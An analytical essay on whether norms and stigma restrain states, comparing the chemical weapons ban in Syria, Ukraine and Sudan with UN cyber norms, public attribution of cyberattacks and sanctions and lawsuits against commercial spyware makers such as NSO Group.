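Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) give the fullest count of chemical attacks in Syria in *Nowhere to Hide*. They examined 498 reports of attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and accepted 336. They blame Assad's government for about 98 percent of these and the Islamic State group for the rest. By May 2020 they had accepted 349 of 519 reports.

The totals depend on counting choices that others might make differently, and there is no agreed definition of a single attack. Lütkefend and Schneider suggest grouping together whatever lands within 1,000 meters and two hours. When details are missing, they merge possible attacks into one, which lowers the count. Other choices may raise it. One highly reliable source is enough for the lowest grade of accepted attack, and much of the evidence comes from groups working in areas held by Assad's opponents. International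 investigators have covered only dozens of cases, and Syria and Russia denied the government's responsibility even for those. The larger total matters for judging how routine the attacks were, but the official findings are enough to show that the government broke the ban repeatedly.

Around 90 percent of the accepted attacks came after August 2013, when sarin attacks on Ghouta, outside Damascus, led Syria to give up its declared stockpile under threat of American air strikes. At least 89 percent of all attacks used chlorine. Schneider and Lütkefend explain that it was cheap, easy to get and less likely than sarin to attract news coverage. Medical workers counted 188 deaths from chlorine and more than 5,000 injuries, an average of less than one death per attack. Chlorine also frightened people out of basement shelters, because it is heavier than air and sinks into them.

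The disarmament deal probably saved lives by removing most of Syria's nerve agents. But it worked on stockpiles that inspectors could count, and Assad's forces kept using chlorine, which inspectors could not take away because it has civilian uses. Similarly, if governments banned a list of software attack tools, attackers could still use ordinary tools for the same purpose.

### Four violators and four tests

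The accusations against Russia in Ukraine and against Sudan also involve everyday chemicals. In May 2024 the US State Department said that Russian forces had used tear gas as a method of warfare, along with chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers use to fumigate soil. It thought they were probably trying to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions. OPCW laboratories have since found tear gas in samples from the Ukrainian front, but the organization was not asked to say who used it. Russia denies the accusations. Sudan's army is accused of using chlorine and other chemical weapons in the war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces that began in April 2023. The United States imposed sanctions on Sudan in 2025 after concluding that the allegations were true. Sudan denies them.

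If the accusations are right, all these governments wanted the weapon. That makes them harder tests of the ban than the many governments that have chlorine but have never had a reason to poison anyone with it. The ban did not stop them. The stigma did not hold when the need was high, either for Iraq in its long war against Iran or for Assad as he fought to stay in power.

The stigma is much more effective at making governments unwilling to admit or defend using chemical weapons. Assad's government, Russia and Sudan have all denied accusations of using them. Price and Tannenwald point out that Germany defended gas as humane in 1915, but neither Italy in the 1930s nor Iraq in the 1980s tried to do so. *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price, 2019) concludes that the violations in Syria were serious but did not erode the norm overall.

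Analysts risk explaining away every violation of the ban. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* describes how commentators thought the norm had survived even though the punitive strikes threatened after Ghouta never came, the Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame, and prosecutions looked unlikely. If a norm is judged to have survived all of that, it might be judged to survive anything, and its survival would be weak evidence of restraint. Price's 2019 article guards against this by also examining the nature of the violations, the reactions of third parties, and whether institutions carry out the rules.

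Other countries have responded to chemical attacks in very different ways. American Legion's *The World's Red Line* recalls that the Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's gas attacks, and argues that violations become routine unless somebody upholds the norm. Syria faced a stronger response. The United States fired missiles at an airbase after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and a year later joined Britain and France in striking government sites after a chlorine attack killed at least 43 people in Douma. Those were two responses to more than 300 attacks, and Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that Assad succeeded in using chemical weapons for strategic ends.

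A book also called *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that applying the taboo made the Syrian crisis worse. Schneider and Lütkefend do not go that far, but they found that the same units dropped chlorine and ordinary explosives from the same helicopters, as parts of one campaign against civilians. They want governments to target the whole campaign. A stigma against one method can make other methods seem acceptable, and a stigma against one kind of cyber attack could do the same.

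### Votes and unpaid bills

In 2021 the OPCW's members also punished Syria for violating the ban by suspending its right to vote in the organization, a penalty they had never used before. They restored that right in July 2026, after Assad's fall, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026)). A penalty is more useful when a government can end it by changing its conduct, although Syria's ended only after the government itself had changed.

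In November 2026, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the 41-member Executive Council, which oversees the work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It received only 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (*росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ*, 2026). The loss is small for a country at war, but Russia keeps running, so it presumably wants the seat. Anger over the invasion contributed to the result, as did anger over poison gas. Poland and Estonia had left the Mine Ban Treaty less than a year earlier, which evidently did not prevent their election.

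Sudan also lost its seat, though the reason is less clear. Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, reports that on November 24, while the council was examining the allegations against Sudan's army, members approved a list of African countries that left Sudan out. Angola, Cameroon and Morocco, which joined the council in the same 2024 election, kept their seats. But Rwanda, which has no part in the allegations, also lost its seat, so some of the change may have been ordinary rotation.

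Checking compliance with the ban costs money, and the United States, the largest contributor, has stopped paying in full. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that by late November the OPCW was missing about €21 million of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that it would pause operations in December to take stock, and it may have to suspend its work in Syria. The United States has accused Russia and Sudan of using chemical weapons, yet it is withholding money from the organization that could confirm the charges.

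Courts may add another penalty, as Syria is moving toward trials over the Assad government's chemical attacks. Proving that a particular officer took part in an attack is harder than proving that the government carried it out. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, warns prosecutors not to charge any detainee with chemical weapons crimes unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence.

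### What carries over to code

The rule against certain purposes is the part of the chemical weapons ban that carries over best to software, because copying a program does not change what its owner intends to do with it. Governments could treat intrusion software as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as testing defenses. The stigma on chemical weapons has already extended to software. In 2022, people were alarmed when researchers showed that an AI model built for drug discovery could also propose toxic molecules.

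The other half of the criterion, about types and quantities, is hard to apply to software. A hundred tons of chlorine at a small waterworks is suspicious, but investigators could infer little from the number of copies of a program, because anyone with one copy can make more. They would need other signs of purpose, such as a list of targets, the identity of a customer, or servers rented for an attack.

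Inspectors can visit chemical plants and check their tanks, pipes and delivery records. Much of the software industry needs only laptops. The main exceptions are companies that sell hacking tools and the data centers that train the largest AI models, where inspectors would at least have a physical site to visit.

The sight of gas victims struggling to breathe can turn people against chemical weapons. The nearest equivalent in a cyber attack is a hospital that turns patients away because its computers have failed.

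The methods used to attribute chemical attacks carry over in part to cyber attacks. Anyone in Syria could have obtained chlorine, so the gas itself was little evidence of who had used it, and investigators looked at how it was delivered. Schneider and Lütkefend found that in the northwest and Aleppo, 92 percent of the attacks used barrels or canisters dropped from the air, and the rebels had no helicopters. Cyber investigators can likewise look for the scarce part of an attack, such as an expensive exploit or detailed knowledge of one particular plant. But a thief can copy a rare exploit, unlike a helicopter, so its use is weaker evidence of who attacked.

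## Have agreed norms restrained states in cyberspace?

Most diplomats who work on cyber attacks have tried to agree on what states should not do with attack software, rather than to ban it. In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, settled on eleven norms, and the UN General Assembly then called on every member to be guided by them. These norms mostly concern acts and targets, which stay the same however often someone copies a program. States still endorse all eleven, but several of these states have attacked or broken into the kinds of systems the norms are supposed to protect.

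### What states agreed

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists eleven voluntary norms. Eight encourage helpful conduct, such as sharing information, respecting human rights online, and weighing all the evidence before blaming anyone for an attack. The other three are closer to prohibitions. States should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm its emergency response teams, or let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

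Critical infrastructure means the systems behind essential services, such as power, water and telephones. Under the norm, a state should not intentionally damage these systems or stop them from serving the public, if doing so is "contrary to its obligations under international law". The American proposal, which the political scientist Joseph Nye quotes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, did not include that condition. The experts also wrote that the norms do not limit anything international law allows. Read literally, then, the norm condemns only attacks that are already unlawful, and governments do not agree on which those are. According to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), only 37 states have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace.

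Each state also decides for itself which of its systems are critical. A later expert group, which reported to the United Nations in 2021, gave health care, energy, water, finance and elections as examples. But an attacker may not accept the victim's list. Nye (2017) observes in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* that Russia clearly did not regard the 2016 American election as protected.

Emergency response teams help victims contain a cyberattack and repair the damage. Under the norm, other states should leave these teams alone, and their own government should not use them to attack anyone. The protection is somewhat like that of army medics, because it covers the teams only as long as they stay out of the fighting.

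Under the norm on vulnerability reporting, states should encourage people to report the flaws that exploits depend on, and should share what they know about fixes. The 2021 experts suggested legal protection for researchers and rules to curb the commercial trade in flaws. If governments did all this, many exploits would stop working. But an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret for its own use breaks no clear promise, and outsiders would rarely find out.

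### A permanent forum

States have kept the 2015 norms through several rounds of UN talks. A group of experts reaffirmed them in 2021, as did a working group open to all UN members. A second working group closed on July 11, 2025, with a report that every member accepted. In that report, the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states described growing attacks on infrastructure, ransomware (which locks a victim's files until someone pays) and a spreading market in intrusion tools, but they added no new norms. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* calls the final text significantly watered down, and Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) questions what states gave up to reach consensus.

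The main result in 2025 was a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, with annual meetings and a review every five years. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that its first session, in March 2026, ended without agreement even on an agenda. In July the Mechanism adopted agendas for two years. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists ransomware, artificial intelligence and attacks through proxies among the threats that delegates raised. Two smaller groups, one on threats to infrastructure and one on helping poorer states defend themselves, are due to meet for the first time on December 7.

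These first results are mostly procedural, and states still disagree about whether to adopt a binding treaty. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements at the July meeting. Russia has sought a treaty since 1999. Nye reported in 2017 that the United States regarded a broad treaty as unverifiable and deceptive. Other governments prefer to apply existing norms. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, thinks great-power rivalry and new technology have outpaced the whole effort.

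The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so any government can veto a decision, much as in the weapons convention that the landmine campaigners had to work around. Governments can also keep critics out. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to take part. A single objection was enough, with no reason required. The landmine campaigners published lists of governments that were holding out, but a group that did the same here would risk being refused admission.

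### Can an accusation shame anyone?

Norms without penalties depend heavily on someone complaining when a state breaks them. In the 2010s, governments began in earnest to publicly name the states behind cyberattacks, which officials call public attribution and often describe as naming and shaming. Egloff (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, says this appealed to governments partly because few other measures had worked.

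Finnemore and Hollis (2020), in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, doubt that publicly accusing states of cyber operations produces much shame. Accused states uniformly deny the charge or decline to comment, then carry on. According to Kristen Eichensehr's review on Jotwell, a website of legal scholarship, they explain this by arguing that shaming requires a norm that people already recognize. A government accused of torture denies the facts or quibbles over the definition because it cannot openly defend torture. The rules for cyber operations are much less settled, particularly between rival blocs, so accused states have less to be ashamed of.

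In their view, accusations can still help create the norm. They call an accusation an "opening bid", a government's proposal that everyone treat a certain kind of operation as wrong. Others may accept the proposal, accept it only for some cases, or reject it. If enough governments keep making the same complaint, it may eventually become a norm or even customary law.

An accuser can say who carried out a cyberattack, reveal how it was done, and condemn it, according to an early draft by Finnemore and Hollis that Berkil describes in *Accusations and International Law in Global Cybersecurity*. Victims often don't reveal how the attack was done, so as not to expose their own weak points. Most also avoid naming a law that the attacker broke, perhaps because someone could cite the same law against them. Finnemore and Hollis suggest this as one reason Iran was reluctant to use legal language about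 Stuxnet, since Iran was itself attacking American banks.

Public accusations do less to establish a norm when governments withhold evidence or don't say which rule was broken. In 2018, the Netherlands published unusually detailed evidence that Russian military intelligence officers had tried to hack the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague. Britain's foreign secretary accused Russia of operating without regard to law or established norms, but the allies did not say which operations had broken which rules. Eichensehr wants governments to publish enough evidence for others to check their claims, which would also make it harder to win support with a false accusation.

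*Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) argues that norms influence states that identify with the group promoting them. Russia has little wish to belong to the group of Western governments that usually accuses it. A study republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that most other states avoid publicly identifying culprits and see responsible behavior mainly as a way to help their economies grow.

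Mazanec and Shamai (2020), in *Stigmatizing cyber and information warfare*, ask whether stigmatizing such warfare is a "mission impossible". They compare cyber weapons with chemical and biological ones and see two obstacles: disagreement about what cyber weapons will be able to do, and the temptation to inflate the threat. Inflated threats helped the campaign against gas in the 1920s, but gas had already killed thousands of soldiers, so the exaggeration had a real basis. Repeated predictions of cyber catastrophe that don't come true may make people less worried. In *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable* (2015), Mazanec had already disputed the claim that great powers were bound to build norms for cyberspace.

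Nye thinks a taboo on attacking certain civilian targets could work if governments kept increasing the damage to a state's reputation from breaking it, though he expects this to take decades. He thinks a taboo on possessing cyber weapons is impractical because a weapon is so hard to tell from a harmless program. In Nye (2022), *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, he wants norms to work alongside other kinds of deterrence.

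### What happened to the accused

The accusations since 2014 give some idea of what breaking these norms costs.

| Operation | Who was blamed | Penalties | Public reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of American trade secrets, up to 2015 | China | US charges against five officers, threat of sanctions | Denial, then a promise not to do it |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | US charges and sanctions | Denial |
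| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | US and EU sanctions, US charges against six officers | Denial |
| Volt Typhoon, exposed in 2023 | China | US seizure of control over hijacked routers | Denial |
| Salt Typhoon, exposed in 2024 | China | US sanctions on one company | Denial |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Russia | Public accusation | Denial |

The 2015 agreement between the United States and China came closest to changing what a government did. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies for commercial gain. In September 2015, as the United States threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The G20, a group of large economies, adopted the same rule that year.

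The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By then the United States had brought its charges, and Xi was reorganizing the army and attacking corruption, which probably left officers less free to steal secrets on the side. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the apparent drop may be due to hackers becoming more careful.

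The promise may still have helped to hold the numbers down for a while, or Xi may have promised Obama something he had already decided to do. Either way, the threat of sanctions and prosecution makes the agreement a poor example of restraint through shame. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft through companies that manage other firms' computers. Britain said the campaign broke China's promises to Britain and the G20. China denied the accusations. Because the accusers could point to a specific commitment, their complaint had more substance than usual.

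The promise did not cover spying for national security, which carried little stigma. In 2015 hackers linked to China took the personnel files of more than 20 million people from the US government. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did."

### NotPetya and its successors

On June 27, 2017, attackers distributed a destructive program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread on its own to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other firms, causing about $10 billion in damage by one American estimate. It also interrupted care at a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Few operations fall more clearly under the infrastructure norm, because the attackers released a program they could not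 control into a country's ordinary business software.

Eight months later the United States, Britain, Denmark, Australia and several other governments blamed Russia's military. Moscow called the accusation groundless. The White House promised "international consequences", and the sanctions that followed in March also covered election interference. In 2020 the European Union sanctioned the responsible unit and American prosecutors charged six of its officers, none of whom has stood trial.

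The penalties came slowly, mainly from victims and their close allies, and they did not end Russia's destructive attacks. An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut remote access to some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia within three months, but this time the accusation added little to the sanctions over the war.

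Still, no government is known to have released another program that spread as widely as NotPetya. Stigma may be part of the reason, but NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Planners could therefore avoid such programs for fear of harming their own side, even if they saw nothing shameful in them. Most of NotPetya's victims have also since fixed the flaws it used.

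### Inside other people's networks

In May 2023 Microsoft and several Western governments exposed a Chinese hacking group they called Volt Typhoon, which had broken into American power, water, transport and communications systems. American agencies later said the group had been in some of these networks for at least five years. It had taken little information useful for spying, so the agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to cause disruption in a crisis, for example over Taiwan.

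Chinese officials said publicly that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang and that Washington had invented the other claims about it. In private they may have been less firm. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, American officials who met them in Geneva in December 2024 took their indirect remarks as an admission, and as a warning about American support for Taiwan. A government that wants its ability to cause harm to frighten a rival cannot hide it completely, and the same is true of minefields.

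Volt Typhoon also exposes a gap in the norm, which covers damaging infrastructure or stopping it from working. An intruder who stays in a power company's network and does neither has arguably not broken the norm. Nye thought it would be difficult to forbid governments to plant code for espionage.

Salt Typhoon, a separate group, broke into American telephone companies and collected call records, and in some cases the calls and messages of politicians. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published technical evidence and named three Chinese companies that they said had supplied China's security services. Even so, the *Financial Times* reported in December that the American government, the main victim and most vocal accuser, had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security to protect a trade truce. In October 2025 China had accused the US National Security Agency of hacking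 the center that keeps China's official time.

### Hospitals

Hospitals ought to be the easiest targets to protect by stigma, because everyone understands why attacking one is wrong and the laws of war already protect them. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that the United States and its allies traced to North Korea, locked computers across the world and forced Britain's health service to cancel about 19,000 appointments. In 2024 American prosecutors accused a North Korean of extorting money from American hospitals and spending it on espionage. North Korea has little trade or reputation left to lose, so shaming gave it almost no reason to stop.

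Most attacks on hospitals now come from criminals, whom the UN norms do not address directly. In 2024 one gang attacked a company that tests blood for London hospitals, and the hospital trust later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Some criminals do seem aware that hospitals are supposed to be off limits. A few ransomware gangs promised in 2020 to spare hospitals during the pandemic, though Corn, in *Norms 2.0*, doubts that anyone believes the promise had a real effect. The gang that crippled Ireland's health service in 2021 handed over the decryption key for free but still threatened to publish patients' data.

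The norm about territory matters most for these attacks. Many ransomware gangs operate from Russia, whose government has usually left them alone. In June 2021 President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits, and hinted at retaliation. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of one gang at Washington's request. Cooperation stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

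Corn, who works in institutional security rather than diplomacy, struggles to identify any cyber norm that is in force. Half of his mail from federal authorities is about attacks on power and water, and half is about attacks on health care. He also notices that people are outraged when an army shells a hospital, but when hackers disable one, they tend to ask why its security was so poor. An organization that expects to be shamed this way has good reason to keep quiet about an attack, which deprives accusers of evidence they need.

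### The latest attacks

In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in western Norway and released about 500 liters of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt. In August, the head of Norway's security police blamed pro-Russian hackers and said they wanted to spread fear. Russia's embassy called the claim unfounded and politically motivated.

A more serious attack came on December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, when hackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats homes for almost half a million people. They wiped or damaged control equipment, but the power and heat stayed on. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said everything pointed to groups linked to Russian services. The government's response team saw links to a group associated with Russia's domestic security service, while the security company ESET suspected the military unit behind NotPetya.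 Russia was already under heavy sanctions, and a further accusation could do it little more harm.

Western governments and their partners do these things too. During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, announced that it had destroyed data at an Iranian bank. It also took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from an Iranian exchange and sent it to addresses from which nobody can retrieve it. The group boasted of both attacks, but Israel has not claimed them. In January 2026, after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Donald Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". Officials told *The New York Times* that a cyber attack had caused the blackout.

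Trump's remark is worse for the norm on infrastructure than a denial would have been, because the United States had sponsored that norm and its president presented a blackout in a foreign capital as an achievement of his forces. An American lawyer might argue that the power system was a lawful military target that night, so the norm's wording would not cover the attack. Much of the world condemned the raid, but the blackout seems to have drawn little separate criticism.

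### Why aren't there more blackouts?

Even so, states may not be ignoring the norms entirely. Intelligence services have had access to a great many power companies, banks and telephone networks, and have seldom shut them down. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, in their 2015 book *Cyber War versus Cyber Reality*, found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had exchanged cyber attacks between 2001 and 2011, and that most of the attacks were minor. Destructive attacks have become more common since then, but are still much rarer than break-ins.

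Valeriano and Maness attribute this restraint mostly to strategy. An attacker gives its code away by using it, may harm bystanders or its own side, and risks retaliation. Drawing on their work, Nye adds that wartime leaders have several times chosen bombs or missiles over cyberattacks because they could predict the results. He also describes "entanglement", in which an attacker can lose by damaging an economy it depends on. China, for example, would suffer if it crippled its American customers. Each of these motives would deter a state from cutting off another's electricity even if nobody thought doing so was wrong, and entanglement works even when nobody identifies the attacker.

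Price and Tannenwald tested the gas taboo by asking whether states held back even when the enemy could not retaliate in kind. In the closest cyber equivalents, states mostly attacked. Ukraine could do little to Russia in return, and Russian hackers cut power there in 2015, and again on a smaller scale in 2016 and 2022. The United States and Israel used Stuxnet against Iran, which was far weaker in cyberspace. States seem to have held back most against rivals who could retaliate, as deterrence theory predicts.

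The limited usefulness of cyberattacks explains much of the rest of the apparent restraint. After 2022 Russia broke the Ukrainian grid mainly with missiles and drones, which do damage that engineers cannot undo by restarting a computer. This was hardly out of respect for the norm. Other attacks were attempted but failed or fell short. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders stopped a program built to cut power to a region, and the attackers who targeted Poland in 2025 clearly meant to do more harm than they did. When an attack fails, the grid keeps running just as it would if nobody had attacked it.

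States seem to have followed the norm against attacking emergency response teams better than the norm against attacking infrastructure, but few would gain much from attacking those teams, so they give up little by obeying it. Better evidence for a stigma would be a state that had working access to a hospital or power grid, wanted to disrupt it, had little to fear from the victim, and still refused because the target was off limits. Such refusals may well have happened. When a lawyer in a cyber command vetoes a target, the veto leaves no public trace, and the norms may matter most in those decisions. But several governments are publicly known to have gone ahead in roughly those conditions, and there is no confirmed public case of one refusing because the target was off limits.

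## Has stigma shrunk the market for commercial spyware?

Governments that break the UN norms risk little except embarrassment. Campaigners against commercial spyware, which private companies sell to governments for secretly breaking into phones and computers, have targeted the sellers, which are easier to hurt than governments. Since 2021 outsiders have punished several of these companies, but the trade as a whole has survived, and the government that imposed most of the penalties has since become a customer.

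### What spyware companies sell

The best-known product is Pegasus, made by NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010. Once Pegasus is on a phone, its operator can read messages, copy photographs, follow the owner's movements and switch on the microphone. Encrypted messaging apps offer no protection, because the operator reads the messages on the phone after the app has decrypted them. Some attacks work only if the target taps a link, but zero-click attacks require no action from the target. NSO's main rivals include Candiru, Intellexa (which sells Predator) and Paragon (which sells Graphite). Candiru and Paragon were also founded in Israel.

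A phone has several layers of defense, so working spyware usually needs a chain of exploits. Independent researchers find many of the flaws and sell them, often through brokers, to the company that assembles the product. Resellers then sell it to police forces and intelligence services, sometimes with training and servers, and investors finance the business. Outsiders find it hard to see who owns what. *Markets Matter* (2024), a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had to distinguish an Intellexa Group, an Intellexa Alliance and an Intellexa Consortium to describe a single seller.

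Hardly any government wants to ban commercial spyware itself. Police say they need it because criminals also use encrypted apps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls commercial hacking tools an essential part of many countries' toolkits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. The stigma has therefore fallen on certain sellers and on the use of spyware against certain people.

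### How Pegasus became notorious

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He sent them to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Its analysts found that the link would have used three previously unknown flaws to take over his iPhone, and they traced the attack to NSO. Apple fixed the flaws within days.

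Reports like this one accumulated for five years without doing NSO much visible harm. In 2019 a buyout valued the company at about $1 billion. Then, in July 2021, Amnesty International, the journalism nonprofit Forbidden Stories and 17 news organizations published the Pegasus Project. They had obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, including one used by President Emmanuel Macron of France, and believed that NSO's customers had picked them as possible targets. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers' targets. A number's presence on the list did not prove that the phone had been hacked. Amnesty's technicians found stronger evidence when they examined 67 phones, 37 of which showed traces of an infection or an attempt.

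Spyware leaves traces in a phone's logs, which analysts can often use to identify the product. The victims also made good witnesses. Many were journalists, and the coverage probably benefited from reporters writing about attacks on their own colleagues.

Governments that bought Pegasus could defend owning it in public, but they treated using it on journalists or political opponents as shameful, something to deny, excuse or blame on somebody else. A senior member of Hungary's ruling party admitted in 2021 that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus, but insisted that the ministry had used it lawfully. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's ruling party, admitted his country's purchase a few months later and denied that anyone had used it against the opposition. In 2022, Spain dismissed its intelligence chief after the Citizen Lab reported that spyware had targeted at least 65 people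 linked to the Catalan independence movement.

### What Washington did

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO, Candiru and two other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American firms need a license to sell a listed company anything covered by export rules, and the department usually refuses. NSO could no longer count on buying American computers, cloud services or exploits. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, warned that NSO might default on its loans. In 2022 NSO's chief executive stepped down and the company cut about 100 jobs. Talks to sell its technology to the American defense contractor L3Harris collapsed that year after the White House objected. Israel, whose defense ministry licenses spyware exports, reportedly cut the number of countries that could buy such tools from 102 to 37.

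In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened American security or that foreign governments were misusing. Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* recounts what followed. The Commerce Department blacklisted Intellexa in 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury froze the American assets of seven people and companies tied to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, and in April the State Department restricted visas for people in the spyware trade.

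The blacklisting did NSO more damage in a year than exposure had done in five. But the Commerce Department justified its decision by citing the journalists, activists and officials whom NSO's customers had targeted, and it would have had little to cite if researchers had not already exposed that targeting.

The United States also had a self-interested motive, which was to protect its own officials. When Biden signed his order, officials said that commercial spyware had targeted, or was suspected of targeting, at least 50 American officials in at least ten countries. An administration concerned only with that threat would have adopted much the same policy. The order also did not condemn spyware as such, and agencies could still buy it from companies that met its conditions.

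### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 users. Federal judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million (Kovacs 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). She also ordered NSO never to target WhatsApp or its users again. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business, so the order may have been a heavier penalty than the damages.

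The order has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 Meta said it had stopped new NSO-linked attempts to trick WhatsApp users into tapping malicious links, and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). Meta's evidence was a statement by one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts that matched earlier NSO tests in their registration, their devices and the servers they contacted. Meta would not say exactly which markers identified the accounts.

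On October 16 Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence, and had not met the standard of clear and convincing proof (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Her ruling does not mean that NSO obeyed the order. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, asks whether a platform can enforce such a ban without exposing how it detects attackers. Apple had already dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 because continuing might have revealed security information. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry.

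Courts require more proof than the public does. An accusation from the Citizen Lab can drive away a company's customers even if it would not persuade a judge, but a binding legal penalty depends on evidence that people defending against spyware have strong reasons to keep secret.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France have tried to turn disapproval of commercial spyware into rules. They launched the Pall Mall Process in London on February 6, 2024, with a declaration by governments, companies and campaign groups on "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". The term covers more than spyware and could include the services of companies that unlock seized phones. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta took part, but the companies whose products had been linked to abuses did not.

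According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), 45 states and international organizations attended a second conference in Paris in April 2025. The conference produced a code of practice for states. CyberScoop counted 21 signatories in the first days, and Romania, the United States, Finland, South Korea, Latvia and Belgium later brought the total to 27. Israel and India, two of the countries where the industry is most concentrated, have not signed.

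The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) resembles the chemical weapons ban in one respect. It permits the tools for "lawful, legitimate and necessary purposes" and condemns their use to suppress free expression or to target people on discriminatory grounds. It has four parts:

- Accountability covers export licenses, which should consider the risk of repression, and steps to shut irresponsible sellers out of government contracts. Governments should also look for ways to impose costs on individual abusers and support victims.
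- Precision means that a government should use the tools only where it needs to, and should publish its policy where relevant.
- Oversight means review by a judge, a legislature or another independent body, and a record of who authorized each use.
- Transparency includes knowing who the suppliers are and having a process for deciding what to do about newly found flaws.

All of this is voluntary, and much of it is tentative. Seventeen of the code's 47 practices begin with the word "exploring". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* points out that the code does not prohibit buying high-risk spyware, or require a government that buys a software flaw to tell the software's maker. The code's strongest link to binding law is export licensing. Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) explains to the code's supporters how existing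 controls can apply to these tools.

On November 11, 2026, 14 of the 43 countries represented at the third conference, including Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, endorsed guidelines for companies. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that the guidelines ask businesses that develop, sell or finance hacking tools to vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and monitor and report abuses. They also ask companies to stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, and to "consider" remedies for victims. Companies did not have to sign the guidelines, which carry no penalties. The organizers expect the pressure to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

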